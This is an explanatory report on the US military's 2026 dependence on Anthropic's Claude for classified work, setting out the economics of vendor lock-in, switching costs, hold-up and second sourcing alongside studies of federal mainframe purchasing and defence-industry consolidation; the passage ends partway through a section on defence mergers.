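# Government dependence on a single frontier AI vendor and the limits it puts on policy

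## What it means for a government to depend on one supplier

A government depends on a supplier when it needs what the supplier provides and could not replace it quickly or cheaply enough to make leaving a realistic option. In early 2026 the US military depended in this way on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude had until then been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, as Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled the leadership's shock at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

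Reporters differ on whether Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for classified military work. Kapoor (2026), in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*, described it as the one AI firm with clearance for confidential military use. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, called Claude one of the few frontier models available for classified work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the accounts may differ because reporters disagree about which models qualify. Whichever account is right, Michael saw no replacement ready for the US Department of Defense (hereafter the Department), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

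Governments depended on single suppliers long before AI. Defence agencies have relied on one company for a weapon part, a rocket engine, a satellite network or an office software suite, and some discovered how dependent they were only when they wanted to change something.

### Sole source, single source and lock-in

A sole source is the only supplier able to deliver what the government needs. For example, many missiles use solid rocket motors, whose fuel contains ammonium perchlorate. As recently as 2020, only one American producer was certified to supply that chemical, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). A second producer was certified in 2021, but demand still exceeds supply.

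A single source is a supplier the government has chosen to use alone, although others exist. GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for unclassified AI work, opened in December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini there until 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Yet the Department had contracts with all three companies before the portal opened. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

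Vendor lock-in occurs when changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a rival offers better terms. By 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, was advising federal agencies to avoid cloud platforms and technologies that would tie them to one product. Software licences can have a similar effect. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) reports that officials interviewed in three parts of the Department of Defense all described restrictive licences that had affected their cloud projects, including the cost and the choice of provider. Other clouds were on the market, but the Department's existing software was an obstacle to using them.

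Official usage is looser than these definitions. GAO has described weapon parts made by one factory as having a "single source of supply", although they are sole-source parts in the sense used here. Letts, McGinn and Beutel, in *Back to the Future*, a paper on defence purchasing, group the two terms together when they complain that the government remains excessively dependent on single- and sole-source suppliers for major sub-systems and components. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ending dependence on a sole source requires someone to build and certify a new production line, whereas ending dependence on a single source may require only another contract. Claude fits neither label neatly, because it was one of four models under contract but by most accounts had no competitor on the classified networks.

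The difference between those two positions is the switching cost, which includes the money, time, lost output and risk involved in changing suppliers. A buyer can bear some of this cost in advance by maintaining a second source, a supplier kept qualified to take over or share the work. Letts and colleagues observe that buyers often turn to second sourcing once demand or costs have risen or the incumbent has performed badly, which is late. A buyer without a second source is open to hold-up, the economists' term for demanding better terms after the deal is made because the other side cannot leave. A customer can also do this to a supplier that has built its business around that customer and cannot easily leave.

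### How a frontier model reaches a classified network

An officer who uses Claude on a secret network gets it through a chain of companies and approvals, and may never deal with Anthropic.

The developer trains the model and can attach a use restriction, a contract term forbidding certain uses. Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Department or a main contractor. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, removes the developer from day-to-day operation but still needs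 the rest of the supply chain.

A cloud provider hosts the model on computers connected to the classified network. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon Web Services. Few companies can provide this hosting at the secret level. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a provider to dedicate the whole infrastructure to secret-level work, separate from its other systems, and to hold a federal contract before it can offer the service.

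The next party is the integrator, a contractor that builds the vendor's model into the software that military users see. Here it was Palantir, whose data-analysis platform sends requests to Claude and shows the results alongside maps, reports and other data. People at Palantir told Albergotti that a language model usually makes up about 10% to 20% of one of its customised applications, often to make a program easier to use or to search data for patterns. This is the company's rough estimate of its own product. It suggests how much of the software is Palantir's, but not how important the model is, since a whole program can depend on a small component.

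A system needs accreditation, or official approval, before it may operate on a government network. DISA describes two steps for cloud services. It first assesses a particular service and grants a provisional authorization, which applies to that service and not to the company. The official responsible for a military system then issues an authority to operate, accepting the risk of using the service for that system's data. An application that runs on another company's cloud needs its own assessment, even if that cloud has already passed.

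Vetting and approval are slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for the facility clearance that let it support classified projects, and the Department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Department added it to its unclassified list, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

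The Department sorts the data that its clouds may hold into Impact Levels, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or exposure would do. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which agencies must still safeguard. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information whose owner wants stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". DISA's guide only covers information up to secret, and other policies cover anything higher.

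According to Palantir's 2025 account, Claude's partners announced in 2024 that it would run in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment through Amazon's model-hosting tools. Claude received authorization for the lower Levels 4 and 5 only in June 2025. An integrator with an accredited environment can bring a model onto a secret network early, and a rival vendor without such a partner has to find another way to get its model there.

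A government can therefore depend on one supplier at any of these layers, and removing the dependence at one layer may leave it in place at the next. If the Department had replaced Claude with another model inside the same application, it would still have needed Palantir and a cloud at the right Impact Level. Accreditation also links the layers, because a service that runs on another company's cloud may lose its provisional authorization if the cloud loses its own. The same kind of dependence exists in hardware. L3Harris and Northrop Grumman compete to make rocket motors, and several newcomers want to join them, but in 2020 they would all have had to buy ammonium perchlorate from the owner of a single plant.

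The number of suppliers under contract is a poor measure of choice. In May 2026 the War Department made agreements with eight companies for its Level 6 and 7 networks, and in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* it promised to prevent "AI vendor lock". Breaking Defense reported that Michael told CNBC it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". But he counted infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon as part of a diverse supply, alongside makers of proprietary models and open-source suppliers, and a second cloud cannot replace a missing model. The Department also did not say when the models would be available.

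### Four options and four questions

A government that depends on one supplier is less able to leave it, bargain with it, set the rules for using its product, or penalise it. The dispute between the Department and Anthropic involved all four options within a few months.

Leaving a supplier means ceasing to use it without losing more than the government can bear. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Department six months to phase them out. In September, officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

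Bargaining means getting better terms from a supplier while continuing to buy from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026.

Setting the rules of use means deciding what the government may use the product for. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude was not safe for those uses. In January, Pete Hegseth, the Department's head, had instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. The Department held that a vendor should have no veto over military operations.

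To penalise a supplier is to harm it beyond the loss of the contract. The instrument used in 2026 was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the US government exclude a supplier from national security systems. One of the statutes behind it defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Department issued designations under two separate laws, according to an appeal brief by Anthropic (2026). It says they protect its systems and are not punishment, so "penalise" here describes their effect on the company, whatever the motive. The California court ruled in August 2026 that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a month later a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

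A government's ability to leave a supplier strengthens its other three options, though not equally. A supplier has little reason to make concessions to a customer that clearly cannot go elsewhere, and a penalty that cripples the only supplier also harms the buyer. But unlike other customers, a government can legislate and can compel or exclude a company by legal order, so it may still be able to set rules for a supplier it cannot replace.

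Four questions make it possible to compare a rocket engine with an office suite or an AI model:

1. How did the dependence arise?
2. What did switching cost, in money and in months?
3. Which policy option did the dependence close?
4. How did it end, if it ended?

The second question covers time as well as money because a defence ministry can often find funds faster than it can certify a new part. The third rarely has a clear answer. When a government stays with a supplier, the public record often doesn't show whether it was unable to leave or looked at the price and preferred to stay.

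### Where the evidence comes from

Economic theory explains how a buyer that chose its supplier freely can end up unable to leave, but it gives no figures for any particular ministry. Statistical studies of public purchasing do give figures, but mostly for goods and services unlike a frontier model. Case histories come closest to answering all four questions, but they are a skewed sample because auditors and reporters tend to write about arrangements that went wrong rather than single suppliers that served well for decades.

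For AI, tests can measure how results change when one model replaces another, but not the months that accreditation and retraining take. The removal of Claude is direct evidence of what leaving a supplier involves, but it is one case, on networks closed to outsiders, and the people best placed to describe it work for the two sides of a lawsuit. The court files contain sworn statements and internal emails, but lawyers assembled them for a dispute over whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether it could manage without Claude. The remedies are also hard to judge, because the classified-network agreements date only from May 2026 and no supplier has yet tested them by refusing the Department's terms.

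## The economic theory of switching costs and hold-up

A government agency can choose the best of several bids and find a few years later that it has only one company to negotiate with, even if the original competition was fair. Economists call this change the "fundamental transformation", a phrase that Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, take from Oliver Williamson. The company that wins the first contract gains an advantage over its rivals in every later round.

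### How a competition becomes a bargain between two

Bidders are roughly interchangeable before anyone signs a contract. Afterwards, both sides start investing in assets that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it. Williamson (2009) calls this asset specificity in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. Such assets lose some of their value when moved to another use or user. His examples include equipment and locations, as well as human skills, which people often acquire only after the contract has begun.

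A ministry that adopts an AI model builds up assets it would lose by switching to another. Its analysts learn the model's quirks, its contractors write software around the model, and its security officials approve the result. If the ministry reopens the competition, a rival, unlike the incumbent, has to offer enough to make up for that loss. Williamson describes this as a "large numbers" bidding competition turning into a "small numbers" exchange, both during the contract and at renewal. The buyer can limit this somewhat by ordering a more standard product, though such a product usually performs less well.

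A complete contract would remove the danger by fixing the price, the quality and the permitted uses for every circumstance. Williamson argues that every complex contract is incomplete, because the people who write it cannot foresee everything. Most of the gaps do no harm because, he thinks, most people do what they promised most of the time without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Problems arise when something large and unexpected happens and one side stands to gain a lot by abandoning the spirit of the deal. With an AI model, the unexpected event might be a military use that neither side had in mind when they signed.

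Economists use the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and one school of thought treats ownership as holding these rights. A company that buys its supplier acquires the supplier's rights, but the supplier's managers lose them and so have less reason to invest. No division of the rights fully protects both sides. When a developer licenses a model to a government, the developer normally keeps the residual rights over the model and the government keeps those over its network, so either can stop the work. If the model is open-weight, the buyer gets some of the rights the developer would otherwise keep.

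### The hold-up argument

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to work out how much one side can take from the other. The owner of a press installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The owner's fixed costs are $4,000 a day and running costs are $1,500, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

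The first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500 a day. The owner will accept, because no other offer is better and the fixed costs are already sunk. The publisher gains almost $2,000 a day at the owner's expense. If there were no second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500 and could lose up to $3,000 a day.

Klein and colleagues think it may be more realistic for the owner of a printing press to hold up a newspaper publisher than the reverse. A newspaper has to come out every day, so the owner can demand more money by threatening to remove the press. The threat is credible even if removal would be illegal, since a short stoppage would cost the publisher a lot before a court could act. The owner could also invent breakdowns or high maintenance bills, which are hard to disprove. Book publishers are in a safer position because books can wait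 and can be printed anywhere in the country. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspaper publishers, unlike book publishers, generally own their presses. Military users are in a position closer to that of newspaper publishers, at least during an operation.

Hold-up can occur without a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Even if the market for presses is open to anyone, the two parties have power over each other once the press is in place. A threat can also be costly even if nobody carries it out. A publisher who fears a stoppage may pay for standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste, hold larger stocks, or choose less specialised equipment to avoid being "locked in".

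Klein and colleagues describe two protections against hold-up short of buying the other company. One is a detailed, court-enforceable contract, which is expensive to write and litigate. The other is that a company that treats its customers badly loses future business. They expect most companies to rely on this second protection to some extent, and it should restrain an AI vendor that hopes to sell to many other customers.

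### Cheap entry, dearer renewal

If vendors know that a customer will be stuck later, they should compete harder to win it now. Farrell and Klemperer show this in a two-period model. Supplying the customer costs any vendor c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching vendors in between costs the customer s. In the second period, a rival can charge no less than c₂, and the customer would also have to pay s to switch, so the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s. Every vendor anticipates this profit, so competition drives the first-period price down to c₁ − s.

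In an invented example, if serving the customer costs the vendor $50m in each of two periods and switching vendors would cost the customer $20m, the customer pays $30m in the first period and $70m in the second. The total is $100m, the same as it would be with no switching cost. A very low opening price is therefore not necessarily an attempt to destroy competitors, and a high renewal price does not by itself prove that the buyer made a bad deal.

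Early discounts rarely offset the higher prices that locked-in customers pay later. Vendors may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of passing them on as discounts. In government, one set of officials may enjoy the discount and leave their successors to pay the premium. Farrell and Klemperer also note that a vendor can exploit a captive customer through low quality as easily as through high prices, and fixing the price in advance does little good if the contract can't specify the quality. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reports that in most models switching costs raise companies' profits and reduce social welfare, but he concedes that there was little convincing empirical evidence.

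How a government compares bids can also affect the price. In the late 1970s, US federal agencies complained that the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large computer purchases, ignored the cost of converting their programs to a new supplier's machines. Cabral and Greenstein (1990) showed in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* that ignoring this cost could make sense. If the buyer counts the conversion cost against rivals, the incumbent can add that amount to its own price. If the buyer commits to choosing the lowest bid regardless, the incumbent can no longer do this, but the government then pays for some conversions it would rather have avoided.

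In the model, ignoring the conversion cost is best when most offices already use the cheaper producer, and counting it is better when most use the more expensive one. Counting only part of it can beat both. In one simulation, with offices split equally between two suppliers and one supplier's costs 10% above the other's, the government did best by counting 21.5% of the conversion cost.

Most of the theory concerns customers who take whatever price they are offered. A defence ministry is large enough to bargain, and *Managing Switching Costs in Multiperiod Procurements with Strategic Buyers* (Lewis and Yildirim, 2005) shows that such a buyer can sometimes turn switching costs to its advantage. In the paper's example, two suppliers serve one buyer over many years, and each supplier's costs vary from year to year. Switching costs make it harder for a supplier that loses its place to return,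 so it accepts lower prices to avoid that. Without switching costs, losing one year's order doesn't reduce a supplier's chance of winning the next, so the buyer can't punish it for asking too much.

Switching costs can save the buyer a large amount. Suppose each supplier's yearly cost is either $100m or $140m with equal probability, switching suppliers costs $20m, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Lewis and Yildirim's formulas then give the buyer a lifetime bill of $1,300m without switching costs and $1,170m with them.

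But the buyer in this example can always carry out its threat because a second supplier is ready to deliver at once, whereas a ministry with only one accredited model has no such option. The advantage from switching costs also shrinks, and can become a loss, as the number of suppliers grows, because competition then keeps prices down anyway.

### When it pays to stay

For a ministry it is useful to divide the switching cost into three parts. S is the direct expense of changing supplier, including new contracts, integration, testing and training. L is the loss in each month when the work goes badly or stops, and T is the number of such months. A buyer that cares only about the total cost should stay with its supplier as long as:

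extra cost of staying ≤ S + L × T

The extra cost of staying is everything the buyer gives up over its planning period by keeping the incumbent instead of taking the best rival offer. The buyer switches only when this exceeds the cost of switching. In Cabral and Greenstein's model of federal offices, the extra cost of staying is just the price difference between suppliers.

In an illustration with invented figures, a ministry that changes supplier has a direct expense (S) of $60m and loses $30m a month (L) during six months of disruption (T). Leaving costs 60 + (30 × 6), or $240m. If the ministry is planning two years ahead, leaving is worthwhile only if its supplier is more than $10m a month worse than the best rival. Most of this cost comes from the disruption. Halving the disruption to three months would lower the total by $90m, whereas a rival that covered the whole direct expense would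 lower it by only $60m. A disruption of twelve months would raise the total to $420m.

Lock-in can restrict policy as well as raise prices. Suppose the vendor forbids a use that a rival would allow, and the ministry values this use at $150m over the two years. The ministry will accept the restriction, because leaving would cost it $240m. It would leave over a restriction that cost it $300m. The $240m limit applies to the combined cost of higher prices and restrictions, so if the vendor already charges $100m more than its rival, the ministry will tolerate a restriction that costs it up to $140m. The vendor may also doubt the ministry's threat to leave over anything that costs the ministry less than $240m.

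A vendor may ask for much less than the $240m ceiling, either to protect its reputation or because it doesn't know how dependent its customer is. A restriction that was part of the original deal is not hold-up, since the vendor is demanding nothing new. A ministry that believes no company should have a say in how it fights may leave the vendor even when staying would cost less.

A government can be right to stay with a vendor on poor terms. Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place at a net gain, after counting the cost of the change. By that standard, a ministry is right to accept $200m of worse terms if leaving would cost $240m, though it may have been wrong to let the cost of leaving grow that high.

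The theory does not give the size of S, L and T, which depend on the task, the network and how ready the rivals are. The people who know most about them often have a stake in the estimate. Cabral and Greenstein point out that the GSA could not easily learn whether an agency was exaggerating its conversion costs to escape supervision or get a bigger budget. An incumbent vendor also has reason to exaggerate, and a rival has reason to promise a quick, easy move. For a classified system, T may be the hardest to predict because it includes the wait for accreditation.

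### What a second source is worth

Suppose a ministry pays $20m a year to keep a standby model accredited and connected, and that a forced switch would lose it $40m with the standby and $240m without. The standby saves $200m each time the ministry has to switch, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a forced switch is above 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. A 10% yearly chance is equivalent to a 41% chance of at least one forced switch in five years.

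The threshold depends on how ready the standby is. If the standby would cut the loss only to $140m, the threshold doubles to 20%. If both models run through the same integrator or cloud provider, the standby won't help if that company fails.

This calculation leaves out the effect on bargaining, which may be the larger benefit. With a standby in place, the ministry will accept terms up to $40m worse, rather than $240m, and an incumbent that knows this has to ask for less. The standby could then be worth having at a probability well below 10%, even if the ministry never used it. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes a similar effect among weapons. If one system becomes too expensive, a military service may buy more of a near-substitute. IDA considers this implicit budget competition much more common than formal contests between such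 systems.

A second source can also help a buyer who doesn't know the incumbent's true costs. *Managing Supplier Switching* (Demski, Sappington and Spiller, 1987) models this case. A rival making the same product will have related costs, so the buyer can use them to judge whether the incumbent is overcharging. The buyer can even do best by switching to a rival with higher costs, because being willing to do so gives the incumbent less reason to overstate its own.

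*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* applies similar reasoning to a weapon that one company develops and begins to produce before a second company bids against it for the rest of the order. The government in this model can also turn to a more expensive alternative system, so it can credibly threaten to stop production if the developer's costs prove too high.

In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) are more sceptical. They conclude from a model of defence procurement that a second source is often of limited value, and that in many instances it leaves expected welfare lower than a sole source would. One general reason for caution is that a second source may compete away the profits that persuaded the developer to invest.

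Dividing an order between two suppliers keeps both in business, but it can also raise the price. In *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts*, Perry and Sákovics (2001) consider a buyer who auctions a larger contract and then a smaller one to a fixed number of bidders. If a company expects to make $10m on the smaller contract, it won't take the larger one for less than $10m in profit, so the buyer pays that premium on both contracts.

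Splitting an order can also help bidders coordinate without communicating. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) studies auctions in which each company quotes one price for the whole order and another for a share of it, and the buyer picks the cheapest combination. In an invented example, half the order costs either company $50m to make, but the whole order costs one company $110m because it strains the factory. In a winner-take-all contest, two equal rivals would bid each other down to $110m. If the buyer allows a split, each can ask $60m for half and $120m for the whole. Neither gains by undercutting the other to win the whole order, because half the order brings a profit of $10m and the whole order at just under $120m brings slightly less. A buyer who splits the order when the totals tie pays $120m, $10m more than in the winner-take-all contest, even though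 production costs have fallen to $100m.

In Anton and Yao (1992), *Coordination in split award auctions*, either company can also veto a split by asking a very high price for its own share, which makes the split too expensive.

*Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) finds that the buyer need not be worse off when companies "bid to lose", a common complaint from critics of defence auctions. Companies do this by asking a high price for the whole order so as to settle for a comfortable share. In the paper's model, the buyer pays less than in a winner-take-all auction when the order is split and more when one company wins everything, so the buyer pays less on average if splits are likely enough.

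These results depend heavily on the assumptions about suppliers' costs. *Split-Award Auctions* finds that splitting an award always costs the buyer more if suppliers' costs follow a "regular" distribution, a standard technical condition in auction theory, but can save money if they don't. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that splitting can also lower the total expected cost when companies learn by producing and have to pay to enter the market. Anton and Yao (1989) add that a buyer may accept a more expensive split because of how it affects suppliers' earlier investments.

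Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, test such ideas with a model fitted to US rocket launches. Their simulated government gains from considering how its current choice will affect future competition when two suppliers compete. If it faces a monopolist that applies what it learns across its rockets, it does better by committing to judge each launch on its immediate merits, because the monopolist must then compete harder against the option of not launching.

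Most of these economic models concern goods like missiles, which a buyer can divide between factories. With AI models, much of the extra cost of a second supplier comes from accreditation and integration, which the government pays for twice however it divides the work. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2022) found that inviting more bidders lowered award prices in US defence purchasing but led to more overruns and delays.

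### Hold-up by the state

A company that has spent years obtaining security clearances and building a special version of its product for a government is vulnerable to hold-up, because the government is the only buyer for that work and can demand new terms. Some of the Department's threats to Anthropic in 2026 could be read as hold-up, though the Department maintains that it was protecting its systems.

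A private customer can threaten only to take its business elsewhere, so the most it can extract is how much more that business is worth to the supplier than the supplier's next best offer. In the printing example, that was $2,000 a day. A state's legal powers remove this limit. If the state bars a company from other work, the company may lose more than everything it earns from the government, and having many other customers no longer protects it.

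Companies that expect this will protect themselves. If the press owner thinks there is one chance in four that the publisher will cut the price to $3,500 a day, the owner needs a starting price of about $6,170, instead of $5,500, to break even on average. If the publisher won't pay that, the owner won't install the press. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call the relevance of this to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". An AI vendor in the same position might ask for more money up front, or offer the government its ordinary commercial product and skip the expensive work of adapting it for classified networks. The government would then have fewer qualified suppliers to choose from and would depend more heavily on those that remained.

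A government may sometimes be right to use its power over a supplier. Punishing one that has broken an agreement may discourage others from doing the same. The effect depends largely on whether other companies see the punishment as a response to that supplier's conduct or as a risk that any supplier would run.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1993), in *Information Technology, Incentives, and the Optimal Number of Suppliers*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to commercial purchasing and find that a buyer will often make more profit by limiting its options and reducing its own bargaining power. This reasoning applies especially well to a state, because a supplier has more to fear from a state than from a commercial buyer. But a state also has more trouble making a binding promise, since it can change the rules that bind it.

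Independent courts and procurement law are the usual protection against hold-up. Williamson notes that the possibility of going to court limits what either party can credibly threaten. The protection is only partial because litigation takes time. A vendor facing a year of lost sales, or a ministry facing a year without its software, may give in even if it expects to win.

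## Statistical studies of competition in defence and federal purchasing

Studies of large samples of contracts show how often incumbents win and how bids and costs change when suppliers disappear. The closest parallel to AI is the federal government's purchase of mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s, when agencies owned a lot of software that ran on only one manufacturer's machines.

### How often agencies kept their mainframe supplier

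*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990) identified 2,282 mainframe purchases between 1972 and 1983 by comparing the government's equipment inventories from year to year. Among offices that had previously used one vendor, 84% of Honeywell's customers bought from Honeywell again. The figure was 73% for Univac, 60% for Burroughs, 56% for IBM and 46% for Control Data, though the Burroughs and Control Data figures rest on about 25 purchases each. In surveys of private companies, IBM kept about 90% of its customers and its rivals kept 60% to 80%.

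An office may buy from the same vendor again because it likes the product. Greenstein therefore fitted a statistical model to between 559 and 613 purchases from the five largest vendors, controlling for the size of the machine, its intended use, the agency buying it and the range of products each vendor offered. Incumbents still had a large advantage. Converted into odds, his estimates imply that having a recently installed machine in the office multiplied a non-IBM vendor's odds of beating any one rival by about 13 to 17. If five vendors otherwise had equal chances, that advantage would raise one vendor's chance of winning from 20% to roughly 76–81%.

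IBM was different because its customers' loyalty depended on which machines they already had. Offices that had only its older machines, such as the 1400 series, were no more likely to choose IBM than if it had never sold them a computer. Offices with machines from the newer 360/370 family were about as loyal as other vendors' customers. Owners of a 360 or 370 could move to a larger IBM computer and keep their software, whereas owners of a 1400 faced an awkward conversion even if they stayed with IBM.

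Many people in the field blamed IBM's losses on Congressman Jack Brooks, whose committee was said to delay orders for IBM equipment. Greenstein thinks incompatibility probably mattered more, though both may have contributed. An AI vendor could lose its advantage in the same way. If its new model forces a ministry to rewrite its software and repeat its tests, the ministry might as well test a rival's model too.

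The amount an office had invested in its vendor's equipment made little difference once IBM was treated separately. Greenstein suggests that most of the switching cost may have come from one-time tasks, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. If so, a buyer can become dependent soon after its first purchase, before it has spent much.

These results do not prove that agencies were locked in, because, as Greenstein acknowledges, nobody can fully separate lock-in from an unmeasured preference for a vendor that suits the office. His sample also leaves out offices that bought nothing, offices that already had several vendors, and systems designed specially for government. In a later article, *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, Greenstein (1995) concluded that lock-in had decided several well-documented purchases, but that it was unclear whether lock-in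 had mattered widely.

### What it cost to change computers

The best cost figures come from auditors who followed agencies through a change of vendor. GAO (1980) examined six competitions in which the replacement computer came from a different manufacturer. The agencies had counted about $6m in conversion costs when they chose the winners, but the actual cost was more than $56m.

| Type of cost | Counted when choosing the vendor | Actual or latest estimate |
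|---|---|---|
| Converting software | $2.1m | $24.1m |
| Running old and new computers together | $0.1m | $20.0m |
| Preparing sites and installing equipment | $2.5m | $6.7m |
| Training | $1.2m | $5.4m |
| Total | $6.0m | $56.2m |

The agencies most misjudged the cost of running two systems at once, which five of the six had ignored. This cost grows with every month of delay. The Veterans Administration expected to convert 260 programs in 12 months but was on course to take 26. GAO calculated that the agency would have saved more than $2.5m by keeping its old computer until a planned new system was ready.

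At the Department of Energy's research centre in Richland, Washington, a contractor estimated that software conversion would cost $366,424, but the cost later rose to about $3.4m. The contractor had based its estimate on 18 test programs for bidders, out of roughly 1,000 programs, and GAO believed these were simpler and better documented than the rest. A ministry that tests a rival AI model on only a few simple, well-documented tasks could also underestimate the cost of switching.

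Switching vendors could still make sense despite high conversion costs. With those costs corrected, the incumbent would have won two of the six competitions. In a third, the new vendor was still cheaper. In the other three, the incumbent had not bid, had stopped making computers or had been disqualified. GAO put the avoidable cost at $5.1m. Six cases are too few to establish a government-wide average, and some final costs were still estimates because the conversions were unfinished. In an earlier report, *Millions In Savings Possible In Converting Programs From One Computer To Another* (1977), GAO estimated that converting programs cost the federal government more than $450m a year and thought agencies could save over $100m of that.

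Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, found that switching costs came mainly from operating systems and application software, and that everyday programming and maintenance decisions affected how hard it would be to leave a vendor. Programs written in a standard language were easier to move than programs written for one make of machine. An agency could therefore lower its switching costs years before it had any reason to leave.

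### Why federal IT contracts attract so few bids

Single bids are common even in markets with many sellers. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) reports that contracts with only one bid accounted for 44% of the federal procurement budget in fiscal year 2015. Kang and Miller studied 17,123 IT and telecommunications contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2015, each worth between $150,000 and about $1m. Agencies awarded 56% of them without competition. Of the 5,030 contracts open to every seller, 35% attracted only one bid.

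Regulations prevented competition for 3,376 contracts, and agencies chose not to compete another 6,183. For the second group, the most common reason, at 64%, was a patent, a copyright or a need for a particular brand, while urgency accounted for 5%. Officials entered these reasons in a database, and an official who prefers a particular product has an incentive to say that no other brand would meet the need.

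Kang and Miller then built a model of how officials find sellers and negotiate with them, using 6,981 contracts where the agency had real discretion. They estimate that officials would attract 4.3 bids on average in a sealed-bid auction, but only 1.6 when they can negotiate. Officials who negotiate can get cheaper sellers to reveal themselves by offering a choice of contract terms, so they need fewer bidders to keep the price down.

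The sellers in Kang and Miller's sample were also very similar. In their model, a seller has on average a 94% chance of being low-cost, and a low-cost seller can do the work for about $41,000 less than a high-cost one. If an official has one seller and looks for another, the chance that the first is high-cost and the second low-cost is about 5.6%, so by a rough calculation the search would save $2,300 on average. Kang and Miller estimate the average marginal cost of searching at $1,700 per contract. They found little sign that corruption or paperwork explained the shortage of bids, although their model cannot be used to determine whether an official is serving the public or a private interest.

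Kang and Miller's study is good evidence that a single bid need not mean a bad price, but it concerns small contracts for fairly standard products. When they assumed that a seller was equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost, the expected number of bids rose to 6.5, because looking for another seller became more worthwhile. Frontier models may differ from one another much more than suppliers of routine network equipment do. On a classified network, there may also be no other accredited seller for officials to find.

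### What the defence mergers changed

In a February 2022 report on competition in the defence industry, the US Department of Defense said that the number of major aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to 3, fixed-wing aircraft makers from 8 to 3, and satellite suppliers from 8 to 4. These counts do not measure how the decline affected contracts.

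Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, tried to measure that effect using records of 4.3 million defence contract actions from the 1985 to 2001 fiscal years, grouped into 97 types of goods and services. The Department had encouraged contractors to merge after the Cold War, and the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

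A company may dominate a market by making the best product, so a simple comparison of concentrated and competitive markets would be misleading. Carril and Duggan instead used the fact that the same merger affected some markets much more than others. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Martin Marietta had about 21% of the market for weapons and Lockheed almost none, so the merger hardly changed that market. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22% and Martin Marietta 5%, so the merger removed a real competitor.

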